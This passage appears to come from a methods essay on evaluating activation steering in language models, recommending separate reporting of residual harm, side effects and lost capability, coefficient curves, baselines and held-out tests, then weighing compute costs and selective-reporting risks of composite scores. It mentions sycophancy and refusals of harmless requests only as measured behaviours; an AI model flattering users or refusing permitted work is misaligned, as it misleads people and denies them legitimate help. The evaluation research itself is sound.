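1. **The reference and the permitted changes.** For every test, the study states what the ideal result is and which differences from it don't count. It says how it scores unreadable replies and refusals, where it cuts off long replies, and which prompts it used for any limit on KL divergence.

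2. **The three errors separately, with uncertainty.** The study gives the starting level of the harm and the amount that remains, and lists added side effects and lost capability by test. It compares the steered and unsteered models prompt by prompt and gives an interval for each change. Improvements outside the target get their own list.

3. **Curves over the coefficient.** Each error has its own curve, from a coefficient of zero to the point where the text breaks down. If the study filters out some settings, it shows them in the curve and marks them.

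4. **Baselines.** The unsteered model belongs in every table and plot, and a second run of it shows how much the replies vary by chance. Random directions show what an equally strong push would do. At the settings he had already fixed, Raj used three kinds of control: vectors of matching length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors with matching KL divergence on unrelated prompts. A plain instruction in the prompt is also a useful baseline, since steering has to offer some advantage over it.

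5. **Tests that played no part in the tuning.** New questions from the same dataset show whether the chosen setting was lucky. Other kinds of task, topics and languages show whether the errors grow elsewhere. The final tests should come after the researchers have fixed the layer and the coefficient.

For sycophancy, such a report could fit on two pages. One plot would show the share of sycophantic replies that remains at each coefficient. A second would show how often the model contradicts users who are right and how often it produces broken text. A third would show accuracy on written maths problems and on questions where the user insists on a wrong answer. All three would use the same horizontal axis, so readers could find the highest coefficient they can accept.

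### The case against

A full report takes a lot of computing time. Siu and colleagues estimate that one evaluation takes one to three hours on a single GPU, and that their whole benchmark takes 280 to 840 hours. Each experiment scores only the setting that the search selected, so curves with seven coefficients could take up to seven times as long. Every random direction in the comparison would need a similar set of runs.

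Precise estimates also require more prompts. Suppose steering changes the verdict on 10% of prompts, with about as many gains as losses. With 110 prompts, the 95% interval for the net change extends about six percentage points in either direction. Reducing that to one point in either direction takes about 3,800 prompts. Small research groups might respond by testing fewer models or methods, which would also be a loss.

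Yang and colleagues limit the work by running their less demanding tests on all 500 concepts and the more demanding ones on only 50. Researchers could also compute rough curves for every method and repeat the measurements with more prompts only for the best few. Once the tests are done, keeping the errors separate takes almost no extra work. Siu and colleagues separated harm from benefit without generating new replies, and the judge in *AxBench* already produces three ratings before the formula combines them.

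Another objection is that developers need a ranking, because they can use only one configuration at a time and a dozen separate scores may not make clear which is best. Long lists of scores also make it easier to present results selectively. Even if a method has no side effects, eleven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 43% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Similarly, someone promoting a method can pick the test on which it happened to do best. A single score that everyone agreed on in advance prevents this.

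Yang and colleagues also checked whether any other method gave more of the concept than the detailed prompt with a smaller composite side effect, and found that the answer hardly depends on the weights. They drew a million random sets of weights for their eleven tests and recomputed the composite each time. When all sets of weights were equally likely, there was no such method in more than 99.8% of draws. When they favoured weights that concentrate on a few tests, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

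This supports the conclusion that steering rarely beats the prompt on both counts, but it doesn't establish a ranking of all the methods. A method that adds more of the concept than the prompt but does more damage may also be one that no other method beats on both counts, and the choice between it and the prompt depends on the use. The individual tests also rank the methods differently. In particular, the ranking by refusals of harmless requests had weak or negative correlations with most of the others.

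The split has critics in audio too, but Le Roux and colleagues question the projection, which the two-question test doesn't use. Steering has a similar problem, though, because one broken reply can lower several scores at once.

A benchmark can still rank methods if its makers fix the weights before the tests and publish the separate errors next to the total. RePS ranks slightly above FLAS on the overall score, but a developer who cares more about relevant answers than about how strongly the concept appears could see from the separate errors that FLAS is the better choice.
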